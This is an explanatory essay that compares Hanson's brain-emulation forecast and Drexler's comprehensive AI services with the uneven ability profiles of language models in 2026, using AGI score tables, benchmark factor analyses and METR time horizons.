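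That range is a better standard than zero for checking the emulation forecast. A perfect copy of a person's brain would be about as uneven as the original, so a J of 0.7 would not be a sign of an alien mind. The typical human J over only two tests would be about 0.5, compared with 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. But J measures only the amount of unevenness. Two minds with opposite strengths could have the same J, so the full profile is more informative than the index.

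### Ten abilities in one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores existing models on ten areas of human ability, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% would be an AGI. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results.

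| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

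GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. Two years later, GPT-5 scored zero only in storing new long-term memories. Its full marks in mathematics mean that it matched an educated adult in subjects from arithmetic to calculus, so the scores don't measure the research-level work that later models do. As with Morris and colleagues' index, the scores are capped, which hides how far ahead a model is in its strongest areas.

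Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can check by hand instead of a fixed set of questions. Developers therefore can't train on the exact test, but two assessors could give the same model different marks. Burnell and colleagues list the definition among several efforts that, they say, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list of faculties treats social cognition as separate, for instance, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include reasoning about other people's minds under on-the-spot reasoning.

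The equal weights are also open to question. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritize breadth, but it isn't obvious that hearing should count as much as reasoning. Doubling the weight of the three memory areas would give GPT-5 a total of 50% and GPT-4 25%. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics instead would give them 66% and 35%. GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 and well short of 100% under any of these weightings.

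Adding the areas together matters more, because strength in one area then makes up for weakness in another. A system that could never form a new memory could still score 90%. To estimate how well a model suits a job, Prunty and colleagues instead use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies abilities, so one very weak ability lowers the result sharply. A geometric mean of the scores in the table above would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That is too harsh for a job that needs no new memories, such as translating a page, but about right for one that consists mostly of learning, so no single total can suit both.

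In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published their own profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI, covering eight groups of abilities. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how heavily each of about 19,500 benchmark questions relied on each ability. A statistical model then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. All six profiles had similar shapes, and differences between abilities were much larger than differences between systems. The systems were strongest at factual memory, language and social cognition. They were weakest at instrumental reasoning and object permanence, which in psychology is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

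Both these results and Hendrycks and colleagues' put knowledge and language near the top. But level 4 in language and level 4 in object permanence may not be equally hard for a person, and Prunty and colleagues have not yet checked their scale against human scores. Their profiles show that the six systems have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, but not how much those patterns differ from a human's. Several of the systems were also small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-nano, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

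### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that rank high on one test usually rank high on others, even though each model's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

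Charles Spearman proposed a single factor, g, in 1904 to explain the same pattern in people. To look for such a factor in models, researchers compute the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites an earlier analysis of 591 models in which the figure was 66%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses more varied tests, the factor accounts for about half. By most of these estimates, the common factor is stronger in models than in people.

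Some of this strength comes from comparing models released in different years. Models from 2025 do better than models from 2019 on nearly everything, so a table that includes both will show high correlations even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Epoch AI warns about this, and Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks. The choice of tests also affects the result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the single factor it found partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that another analysis found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant aspects of intelligence.

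Models can be very jagged even with a perfect common factor. Suppose three models have z-scores of 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 in visual puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at puzzles, which gives it a J of 1.5. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because its formula subtracts each test's average across the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

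An average adult, with a z-score of 0 on both tests, does not fit this ranking. The adult is last in mathematics and joint first in the puzzles, so no single scale can place all four correctly. A scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of Epoch's Capabilities Index, can therefore work well for comparing models with one another but poorly for comparing them with people.

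Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything when it grows, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation in a second, borderline significant component of the scores. It nicknamed this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models did well at tasks that require using software over many steps and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

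Krakauer thinks the common factor weakened when developers began training models to reason at length. Its share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. But four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

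### What makes models uneven

Training data is the most obvious cause of unevenness, because people don't write everything down. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that progress has been fast where training data and tests are plentiful and slow where they are scarce. Text records the results of thinking much better than the thinking itself. A published proof, for instance, rarely includes the author's abandoned attempts or shows when the author decided to give up on them.

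Researchers' choice of tests may reinforce the gaps. Mineault and colleagues found little that tested abilities such as social reasoning or flexible changes of strategy in the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used to launch three models in late 2025. Fang and colleagues sorted almost 16,000 research papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Language meaning and reasoning each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 areas appeared in fewer than 2%.

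However, models aren't necessarily weak in the neglected abilities. Mineault and colleagues count social reasoning among the missing abilities, yet social cognition was one of the strongest in Prunty and colleagues' profiles. Prunty and colleagues caution that models may have seen similar test questions in training, which would make this result less reliable. But AI has also outperformed professional canvassers at persuading strangers, which seems hard to do without some grasp of people.

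A second cause may be that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Morris and colleagues conjecture that training on checkable rewards may increase jaggedness. The profile in late 2026 fits this fairly well, with mathematics at the top and judgement further down. Krakauer's common factor also weakened around the time that models trained to reason arrived, though this evidence comes from only four models. But checkable rewards can't explain the whole profile, because breadth of knowledge was already a strength of GPT-4 and comes mainly from pretraining.

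Mineault and colleagues go further and argue that models lack certain mental functions that are hard to infer from human behaviour, such as metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They asked three leading models of the time to write a small web app for practising chess endgames, ten times each. The models usually wrote competent code for the board but filled it with illegal positions. In a separate session, Anthropic's coding agent kept repeating its approach after being told about the errors, although it could have checked the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

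Mineault and colleagues base their statistical argument on METR's time horizons. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. They put the ratio at about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, and at 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, which they interpret as an ability to notice mistakes and recover. Over the same period, the models' 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. On their reading, developers made each step more reliable without giving models the human ability to recover.

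This pattern is interesting but is weak evidence of a missing function. The human ratio comes from a curve drawn through only two points, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and a 20% rate at 16 hours. The models' ratio is less constant than the average suggests, since METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give 0.09. An agent can also have a low ratio without recovering from mistakes. If it fails at some kinds of task almost immediately and completes others reliably, its average risk of failure falls with time because the attempts at the tasks it can't do have already ended. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some long tasks and always failed at others, which suggests this sort of mixture.

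Recent results have also made one of Mineault and colleagues' examples outdated. They cite the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models struggle in new situations with unknown rules. A month after they revised their paper, GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, so at least part of what looked like a missing mental function was a memory problem. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary AI research might remove jaggedness before neuroscience data can help.

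The score of zero for storing long-term memories results from the model's fixed weights, and better training data or rewards wouldn't raise it. Developers would have to change how the system works or give it external notes good enough to do the same job. Different weaknesses probably have different causes, and more data will correct some sooner than others.

### Whether unevenness is shrinking

Language models have improved in their weakest areas. GPT-5 scored above zero in three areas where GPT-4 scored zero, and Gemini 3 Pro moved from below the human average to above it on ARC-AGI-1. In Prunty and colleagues' profiles, the strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out for planning, scoring 4.25 on their logarithmic scale compared with 2.37 for the next-best system. Its lead in knowledge and language was much smaller. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among its weakest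 abilities.

Whether the gap between high and low points has narrowed depends on how one measures it. The standard deviation of the ten scores in *A Definition of AGI* rose slightly, from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, but fell by almost half relative to the average score, from 99% to 55%. The result also depends on whether scores have a ceiling. If a model improves from 2 to 10 standard deviations above people in mathematics and from 1 below to 1 above them in visual puzzles, its J falls from 1.5 to 1.0 with a ceiling of 3 but triples to 4.5 without one. The index with a ceiling is better for finding what a model still can't do, and the one without is better for describing how unlike a person it has become.

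The selection of tests has the opposite effect. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention. When models master one benchmark, researchers look for another that models fail, so published results will include striking weaknesses as long as any can be found. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero, and scores on its replacement presumably will too.

Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to stay uneven, but they also describe the opposite view, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. No measurement so far rules this out, but the system would have to make lasting improvements through its own work, and GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 on storing new memories.

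## Human minds run faster

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes software copies of human brains, called ems, short for emulations. Hanson defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain. Like a person, an em should remember the first week of a new job during the second. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em usefully, apart from a limited set of tweaks.

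An emulation copies a particular brain, while brain-inspired AI borrows general ideas from neuroscience, such as networks of simple connected units, and can be built without scanning a brain. A language model is a network of this kind trained on the writing of many people, so it imitates what brains produced without copying any of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscles. Yudkowsky also treated emulations as separate from AI in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He placed emulations in the "modified-human family" and expected them to resent exploitation as people do.

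### Hanson's argument

Hanson's case starts from old software. A program called an emulator lets a new computer run software written for an obsolete one. Its author has to know how the old machine responded to each instruction, but doesn't need to understand the software. Hanson used this analogy in an interview, Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, and named three technologies that would do the same for a brain. With those technologies as the first three premises, the argument runs as follows:

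1. Scanners will record a brain's cells and connections in enough detail.
2. Models of each type of cell will reproduce how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.
3. Computers will become cheap enough to run the whole model.
4. The model will then think as the scanned person did, so its builders need no theory of intelligence.
5. Other AI will improve too slowly to reach human level before all this is ready.

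The writer Tim Lee objected that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. A designed machine has a specification that lists which details matter, and the brain has none. Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, that a brain's function is to turn input signals into output signals, and that systems with this function tend to keep the signals separate from their other physical details. If so, an emulation can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones argues instead, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, that an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which makes the project infeasible.

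Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could get far without a theory, but Hanson expected them to make the first emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter, so emulations wouldn't stay at human level for long. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed. This supports his position if most of the efficiency gains come from removing surplus detail, but nobody can know whether they do until an emulation exists.

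Hanson defended the fifth premise in a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Programmers build software from modules, which makes it small and quick to write, but it decays faster as people change it. He thought brains were far better integrated, and that for a long time it would take "unrealistically large investments" for artificial software to match them at what they do best. He also called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent general AI through a few key insights. He raised his estimate of the chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future from at least 5% in the book to 80% in the post.

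### What the picture predicts

If the first human-level machines were emulations, they would have a human mix of strengths and weaknesses. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive humans, who would be about as elite as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Such an emulation would excel at its profession and still see, remember and hold a conversation about as well as other people.

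An emulated human mind, or em, would also learn on the job. Hanson expects an em's productivity to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, and thinks that within a few subjective centuries it would become too inflexible to compete. An em would also keep its identity, and in Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* it remembers having been the scanned human. All copies of one person form a "clan" with a single name, such as John, and trust one another more than families do now.

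The main economic advantages of ems, or emulated human minds, are copying and speed. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times, so the training cost per worker would almost vanish. The cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Ems would typically run at a thousand times human speed.

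A 2016 review on Econlib complained that the book tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me", and estimated that only about 2% of it concerns the lives of biological people. This is a serious objection about whose lives matter, but the predictions above depend only on ems behaving like the people they came from.

### A year in 8.76 hours

An em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a year in 8.76 hours. If it works 12 hours per subjective day, as Hanson suggests, it does 4,380 hours of work in that time, which would take a person more than two years in an ordinary full-time job. It retains what it learns about the work, the customers and its own mistakes.

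A language model could spend the same 8.76 hours on the same job. METR found that agents are several times faster than professionals on the tasks they complete. If "several" means five, the model would do about 44 hours of human work, roughly a working week. Its weights don't change as it works, so it keeps only what is in its notes and files. Notes can lose a lot of information, and GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only notes.

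A thousand ems running at ordinary human speed also live through a total of 8,760 hours by the evening and, on Hanson's cost rule, need about as much hardware as the single fast em. However, each of them has only one day of experience. This makes little difference for a thousand separate tax returns, but the fast em is far ahead on a proof in which every step depends on the last.

Hanson's forecast narrows this contrast because he expects "spurs" to do most em work. These are copies made at the start of a working day that retire or end by its close. Many spur tasks take a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because they need no rest or leisure afterwards, but they give up the chance to learn from their tasks. A language model agent that starts from trained weights, does one job and stops is much like a spur. However, an em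 clan could let one copy keep learning and make the next day's spurs from it, whereas someone has to train a new version of a language model.

### Which came first

In 2008, Hanson guessed that brain emulation would take about two to six decades, or until 2028 to 2068, so it isn't late yet. He thought it more likely than hand-coded AI to succeed first. Yudkowsky thought the opposite, a disagreement Hanson called modest. In his book, Hanson went further and said that when emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities.

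That forecast looks wrong. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test in 2025, which is past halfway, and later models are stronger. The test isn't Hanson's measure, and that score need not mean 57% of the work is done. Still, no emulated human was close to ready at the time.

The closest attempt Schons describes is a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring because their MRI scan of one author's brain was a million times too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 connections, five to ten times fewer than real neurons have.

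Small brains are also hard to emulate. A group at Berkeley modelled all 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly with their real wiring and reproduced one act of feeding and grooming, but the virtual fly didn't fly, learn or court. Researchers have never recorded the activity of more than half the neurons in a tiny worm at once. Hanson was therefore right that computing power would not be the main obstacle. Modellers instead lack data about what living neurons do, which they need to set the parameters of each cell model.

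Schons is still fairly optimistic. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Schons now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of new ways of enlarging and colouring tissue and AI that traces neurons. He expects a human emulation within decades, though not in the next few years.

The order in which the technologies arrive affects how suddenly emulations would matter. Kaj Sotala notes in a summary of the debate that a first emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would give its owner no special advantage. But if computers became extremely fast before scanning and cell models were ready, the first emulation might run a thousand times faster than a person. The Fudan simulation ran at close to the slower of these speeds, but it was far too crude to think.

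The blogger Scott Alexander concluded in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that Hanson's route, brain emulation, looked less likely because machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading. This counts only mildly in Yudkowsky's favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hanson had given emulation a 60% chance of coming before other AI, and Yudkowsky had given it 40%. If other AI comes first, Yudkowsky had given that outcome 60% and Hanson 40%, so the odds shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

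Both men also described the alternative to emulation as hand-coded AI, but nobody hand-codes a language model's abilities. This weakens the fifth premise more than the dates do. Hanson expected artificial software to lag because programmers assemble it from separate modules. Pretraining instead adjusts all of a network's weights together, without a brain scan, and the result may be as tangled as a brain.

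In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson keeps the forecast while allowing that computers may take many jobs before ems exist. Ems would then run on the same fast hardware as other software and take some of those jobs back, much as walking has survived alongside cars. This could happen, but it becomes less likely with every task that other AI learns to do well. The 80% estimate is also hard to check. It concerns a period in which more than X% of world income pays for em work, within D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as a median worker. Hanson gave no values for X or D and set no deadline for ems to arrive.

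### Copies, speed and the human profile

Developers can copy language models as easily as Hanson said they would copy ems. Anthropic's September 2026 figure for agents running at once is about 30,000. Together, that many agents accumulate 30 years of running time in 8.76 hours, although each runs for less than a day. The number is a poor measure of how many employees they could replace, because agents do different tasks and often fail.

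Carl Shulman and Hanson also disagreed in the debate about whether copies would work together. Shulman argued that a group could copy one loyal expert many times and regularly restore the copies from saved versions, giving it a workforce more united than any in history. Hanson doubted that early copies would be so cooperative and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Language models are closer to Shulman's case in one respect, because every new conversation starts from the same weights and experience can't gradually make the copies diverge as it would with ems. The copies may still fail to cooperate or to do what their owner wants.

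Any digital mind could be fast and easy to copy, so neither result is evidence for emulation over the alternatives. The human profile, learning and identity are better tests because they follow from copying a brain rather than from running on a computer.

| Prediction | Language models in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations arrive before other broadly capable AI | Language models are in wide use, and there is no human emulation | Wrong so far |
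| Cheap copies | About 30,000 agents at once | Right, but rival forecasts agreed |
| Adjustable speed, typically 1,000 times human | Several times professional speed on tasks completed | Right in direction, much too high so far |
| Human-shaped profile | Research-level mathematics alongside weak physical skills | Wrong |
| Learning on the job | Fixed weights, with notes and files as memory | Wrong, though short tasks resemble a spur's |
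| Lasting personal identity | Shared weights, and no one person's memories | Wrong |

GPT-4 and its successors do not fit the even profile of abilities, even allowing for how uneven people's abilities are. They have had a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. A mathematician may be a poor driver, but a person who solves research problems in a dozen fields can also reliably say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

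### Whether language models are partial emulations

In a live 2011 debate, Hanson said that machines were far behind human minds and would have to "somehow get what's in our head transferred over to them". A brain scan would transfer everything at once, whereas pretraining transfers some of it through text, which is why some people describe language models as partial emulations.

A little notation shows what the phrase gets right. Let s be the complete state of a person's brain, including the strength of every connection. An emulation receives an input x and produces an output y and a new state:

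(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = F(sₜ, xₜ)

where F approximates that one person's brain. Pretraining fits a different function, the probability of the next token w after some text c. If a stands for the possible authors of the text, this probability is

P(w | c) = Σₐ P(a | c) · P(w | c, a)

A good predictor has to behave roughly as if it stored a list of authors, although the network doesn't contain one. When a text begins like a contract, lawyers get most of the weight in the sum, and the likely next words are the ones lawyers use. This is how a model can pick up the concepts, style and manners of almost any group that writes a lot. But the formula averages over authors, and it contains nothing like the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, in which what just happened permanently changes a person. Memories that nobody wrote down are also missing.

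*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes the strongest scholarly case for the resemblance. It argues that training makes language models "implicit computational models of humans", which it calls *Homo silicus*. Economists already reason about an imaginary, perfectly rational *Homo economicus*, and they could study a language model's choices in a similar way. The authors have a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, and one of them advises Anthropic.

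*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) claims much less. It treats the models as powerful pattern matchers that can help predict human answers within stated limits, and warns that accurate predictions don't imply calibrated uncertainty. If 60% of people would accept an offer and a model accepts it every time, the model matches the majority but misses the 40% who would refuse. The paper therefore recommends comparing models with human results under a plan fixed in advance, and checking separate groups of people. An emulation of one person would have a similar problem if used to represent a country, though it would still be right about that person.

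Behaving like a person doesn't show that a language model thinks like one. The host of Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026) thinks language models clearly pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. But he treats whether they think like people as a separate question. The title's "cousins" is a better description than "copies". Language models share a good deal with people because they learned from them, and social cognition was one of the strongest areas in Prunty and colleagues' profiles. But reinforcement learning then rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it, so the resemblance can weaken as training goes on.

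"Partial emulation" is therefore a reasonable description of the information the models contain, but it is misleading about how they work. More text only gives a better estimate of what people write next, so it doesn't follow that the missing parts will appear as the copy gets more complete.

### Later versions of the picture

Hanson compared ems with language models in a February 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The interview covered the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, and why chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to how AI performs in the economy. The scepticism about benchmarks has held up, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks while its best model scored close to full marks in research mathematics. The horizon of 60 to 90 years is harder to defend after the progress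 of 2025 and 2026.

Ozyrus (2023), in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, suggested that agents built on language models could bring about the em economy long before brain scanning was ready. One commenter asked whether the original age of em was supposed to last only about two years. Hanson had estimated that it would last a year or two before the next era began, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em.

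The best-known later version of this idea is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He imagined millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei kept Hanson's copying, speed and elite workforce but dropped the brain scan. Hanson's workforce, however, came from about a thousand different people, so one clan of copies could cover for another's weaknesses. Copies of a single model all have the same gaps, and the six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled had similar ones, so adding more copies, or even a rival company's model, may not fill them.

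## Specialised systems and bundles of services

If every copy of a model has the same gaps, one remedy is to build a separate system for each missing skill. Engineers built most AI this way before language models, and Drexler expected superintelligent abilities to come from the same practice.

### Narrow in skill and narrow in goal

Writers on AI use "narrow" in two senses. A system is narrow in skill if it can do only a few kinds of task, and narrow in goal if one fixed aim governs everything it does. Bostrom's paperclip machine is narrow only in goal, because making as many paperclips as possible would require it to be good at mining, engineering and probably politics.

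Game-playing programs are the clearest examples of narrow skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, played only Go. It learned without any human games, by playing against itself and adjusting a single neural network to make winning moves more likely. According to *Learning to play Go from scratch* (2017), a commentary in Nature, it then beat AlphaGo, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to none.

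A narrow system can come from a general method. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero, as an algorithm that takes the rules of any two-player strategy game and trains a network to play it almost perfectly. But training a network on Go doesn't teach it chess. Drexler argued more generally that even an ideal learning algorithm would only make it possible to acquire a given skill, and someone would still have to supply the time, data and computing power.

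### Drexler's case for services

Drexler started with the jobs people would pay for AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these jobs requires every ability an AI could have, but meeting a general demand for AI requires a way to keep adding abilities. He therefore treated general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argued that developing them could itself be a service. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) serves the same purpose as the "general" in AGI.

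Drexler described how AI could improve without systems modifying themselves. If a client asks for a system that translates medical records, for example, one service interprets the request, others propose designs and then train and test a translator, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. The translator has the new ability, while the systems that built it remain unchanged. Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what to search.

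Drexler's argument relies on research dividing into loosely connected tasks. Training algorithms, benchmarks and computer chips already have separate specialists, which supports his view. Deciding which of these areas to prioritise over the next year is harder to hand to a specialist, because the decision draws on all of them.

He also argued that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He thought people who imagine a self-improving agent treat it as simple, although it would have to contain a complete automated research programme. Its builders would need all the abilities of the services and would then have to combine them in one autonomous system, which would add work but little benefit. He expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to run on substantially distinct systems, each using narrower ones.

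Specialised systems could still know a great deal. Drexler thought a translation service might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, even though its only job was to translate. A model's broad knowledge is therefore not evidence against his forecast, but one system doing many different jobs would be.

One weakness in the case is that an agent that could earn money with almost no supervision would be very valuable to its owner, even though it might add nothing to the economy as a whole that a set of services couldn't provide. Drexler himself thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to, but he argued that they had no compelling practical reason to do so.

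### One model, many services

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought its abstract account of AI development fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. OpenAI had published GPT-2, an early language model, a month after the report came out.

He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, so his first surprise was that a single technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code. He didn't think this ruled out his account. In his view, generality made specialisation easier, because developers could fit a general model to a particular role with extra training or just with instructions.

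By late 2026, a single model can do far more kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems, works out the rules of unfamiliar games and operates ordinary software through a screen. Developers also sell smaller and cheaper models, such as GPT-5-nano, but these too are general-purpose. Drexler expected the pressure to economise to make systems more specialised, but so far it has mostly produced less capable general-purpose models.

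Much of the specialisation now happens outside the weights, in the instructions, files, tools and harness that surround a model. These can greatly affect performance. Astra, for instance, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. The same general model can therefore reach customers as a coding assistant or a research assistant, each with a definite job. That part of the services forecast has held up well.

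Drexler told readers to focus on services and not on how engineers implement them. The rest of his forecast can be defended if one model with a thousand uses therefore counts as a thousand services, but the forecast is then nearly impossible to get wrong, since any useful AI performs some service. His statement about distinct systems is easier to check, although he hedged it by writing that developers "will or readily could" build services that way. Developers mostly did not build them that way, although they could have.

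Language models weakened the complexity argument more. In his review, Drexler conceded that they showed how one system could contain broad abilities, and that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his claim. He had assumed that someone would have to integrate the parts. Pretraining avoids most of that work because it uses the same measure of error for contracts, poems and computer programs. The same adjustments to the weights improve the model's performance on all of them, and no engineer has to design a connection between the legal part and the programming part.

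Costs point the same way. Let s be the cost of building a specialist system for one task, G the cost of training a general model and a the cost of adapting it to one task. For K tasks, the general model is cheaper when

G + K·a < K·s, or K > G / (s − a)

If a specialist system hypothetically cost $5 million to build, a general model $1 billion and each adaptation of the general model $50,000, the general model would become cheaper at 203 tasks, and an economy has many thousands. Most of those tasks are also too rare to provide enough data to train a specialist. The cost comparison leaves out running costs, which favour a small specialist for a job done billions of times a day. Drexler's distinct systems may therefore remain in use longest in high-volume work.

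His fallback position was that serious applications would combine several models. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, and thought that even leading language models would use more than one model internally. An agent that calls a search engine or a chess program is a modest version of this. However, the model coordinating these tools has broad skills of its own, while in the 2019 report generality came mostly from the collection of services.

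Drexler also revised his view of agents. He wrote in 2023 that the world still looked like one of AI services, but that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them. He was right about this. Tens of thousands of agents run at once at Anthropic alone, so some people clearly find general agents worth paying for. His 2019 argument about value has therefore failed for agents in general, but it remains untested for agents that rewrite their own weights. Today's agents don't do that, and it was part of what Drexler meant by an AGI agent.

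### Learning kept apart from performance

Good and Bostrom both defined superhuman intelligence by what a system can do. Drexler objected that people also use "intelligent" for the ability to learn. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. Human minds combine the two abilities, but he pointed out that even a person can have one without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the solutions intelligent.

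A language model in use is rather like that scientist, in that it is good at mathematics but cannot store new long-term memories. Drexler's 2019 comparison of people and AI systems, with a column added for current models, shows how closely he anticipated this arrangement.

| | People | AI systems (Drexler, 2019) | Language models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Unified | Separable | Mostly separate, since weights stay fixed in use |
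| Experience | Individual, one thing after another | Aggregated, in parallel | Parallel across copies, pooled only if developers train on it |
| Learning from experience | Inherent | Optional | Optional, with notes and files as a partial substitute |
| Passing on knowledge | Instruction and study | Download | Copying weights, but also written instructions |

The last row is the least accurate. A user can teach a model something by giving it a document, as a manager might with a new employee, and the comparison did not account for this.

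In his review, Drexler thought language models had reinforced the distinction. Developers had always been able to stop a system from learning once it was in use, and pretraining showed that a system could also learn an enormous amount by predicting text, without trying to achieve anything. He found this somewhat reassuring because he considered learning this way safer than acquiring general abilities through extensive practice in acting on the world.

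That reassurance is weaker now. Reinforcement learning rewards long series of actions that succeed, so it combines learning and acting again during development. The two remain separate after release, as Drexler's 2019 argument required, but by then a model has now had a lot of practice at pursuing results.

The separation also has greater drawbacks than he allowed. He proposed replacing learning on the job with collecting experience from many copies, retraining centrally and sending out an upgrade. His example was self-driving cars, which together could gather millions of miles of experience a day. This works for driving because one junction is much like another. Copies of a model working in different offices also learn things that are true of only one office, such as which spreadsheets are unreliable, and pooling that knowledge does not help the other offices. Such knowledge is part of the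 advantage that experts have on a familiar project.

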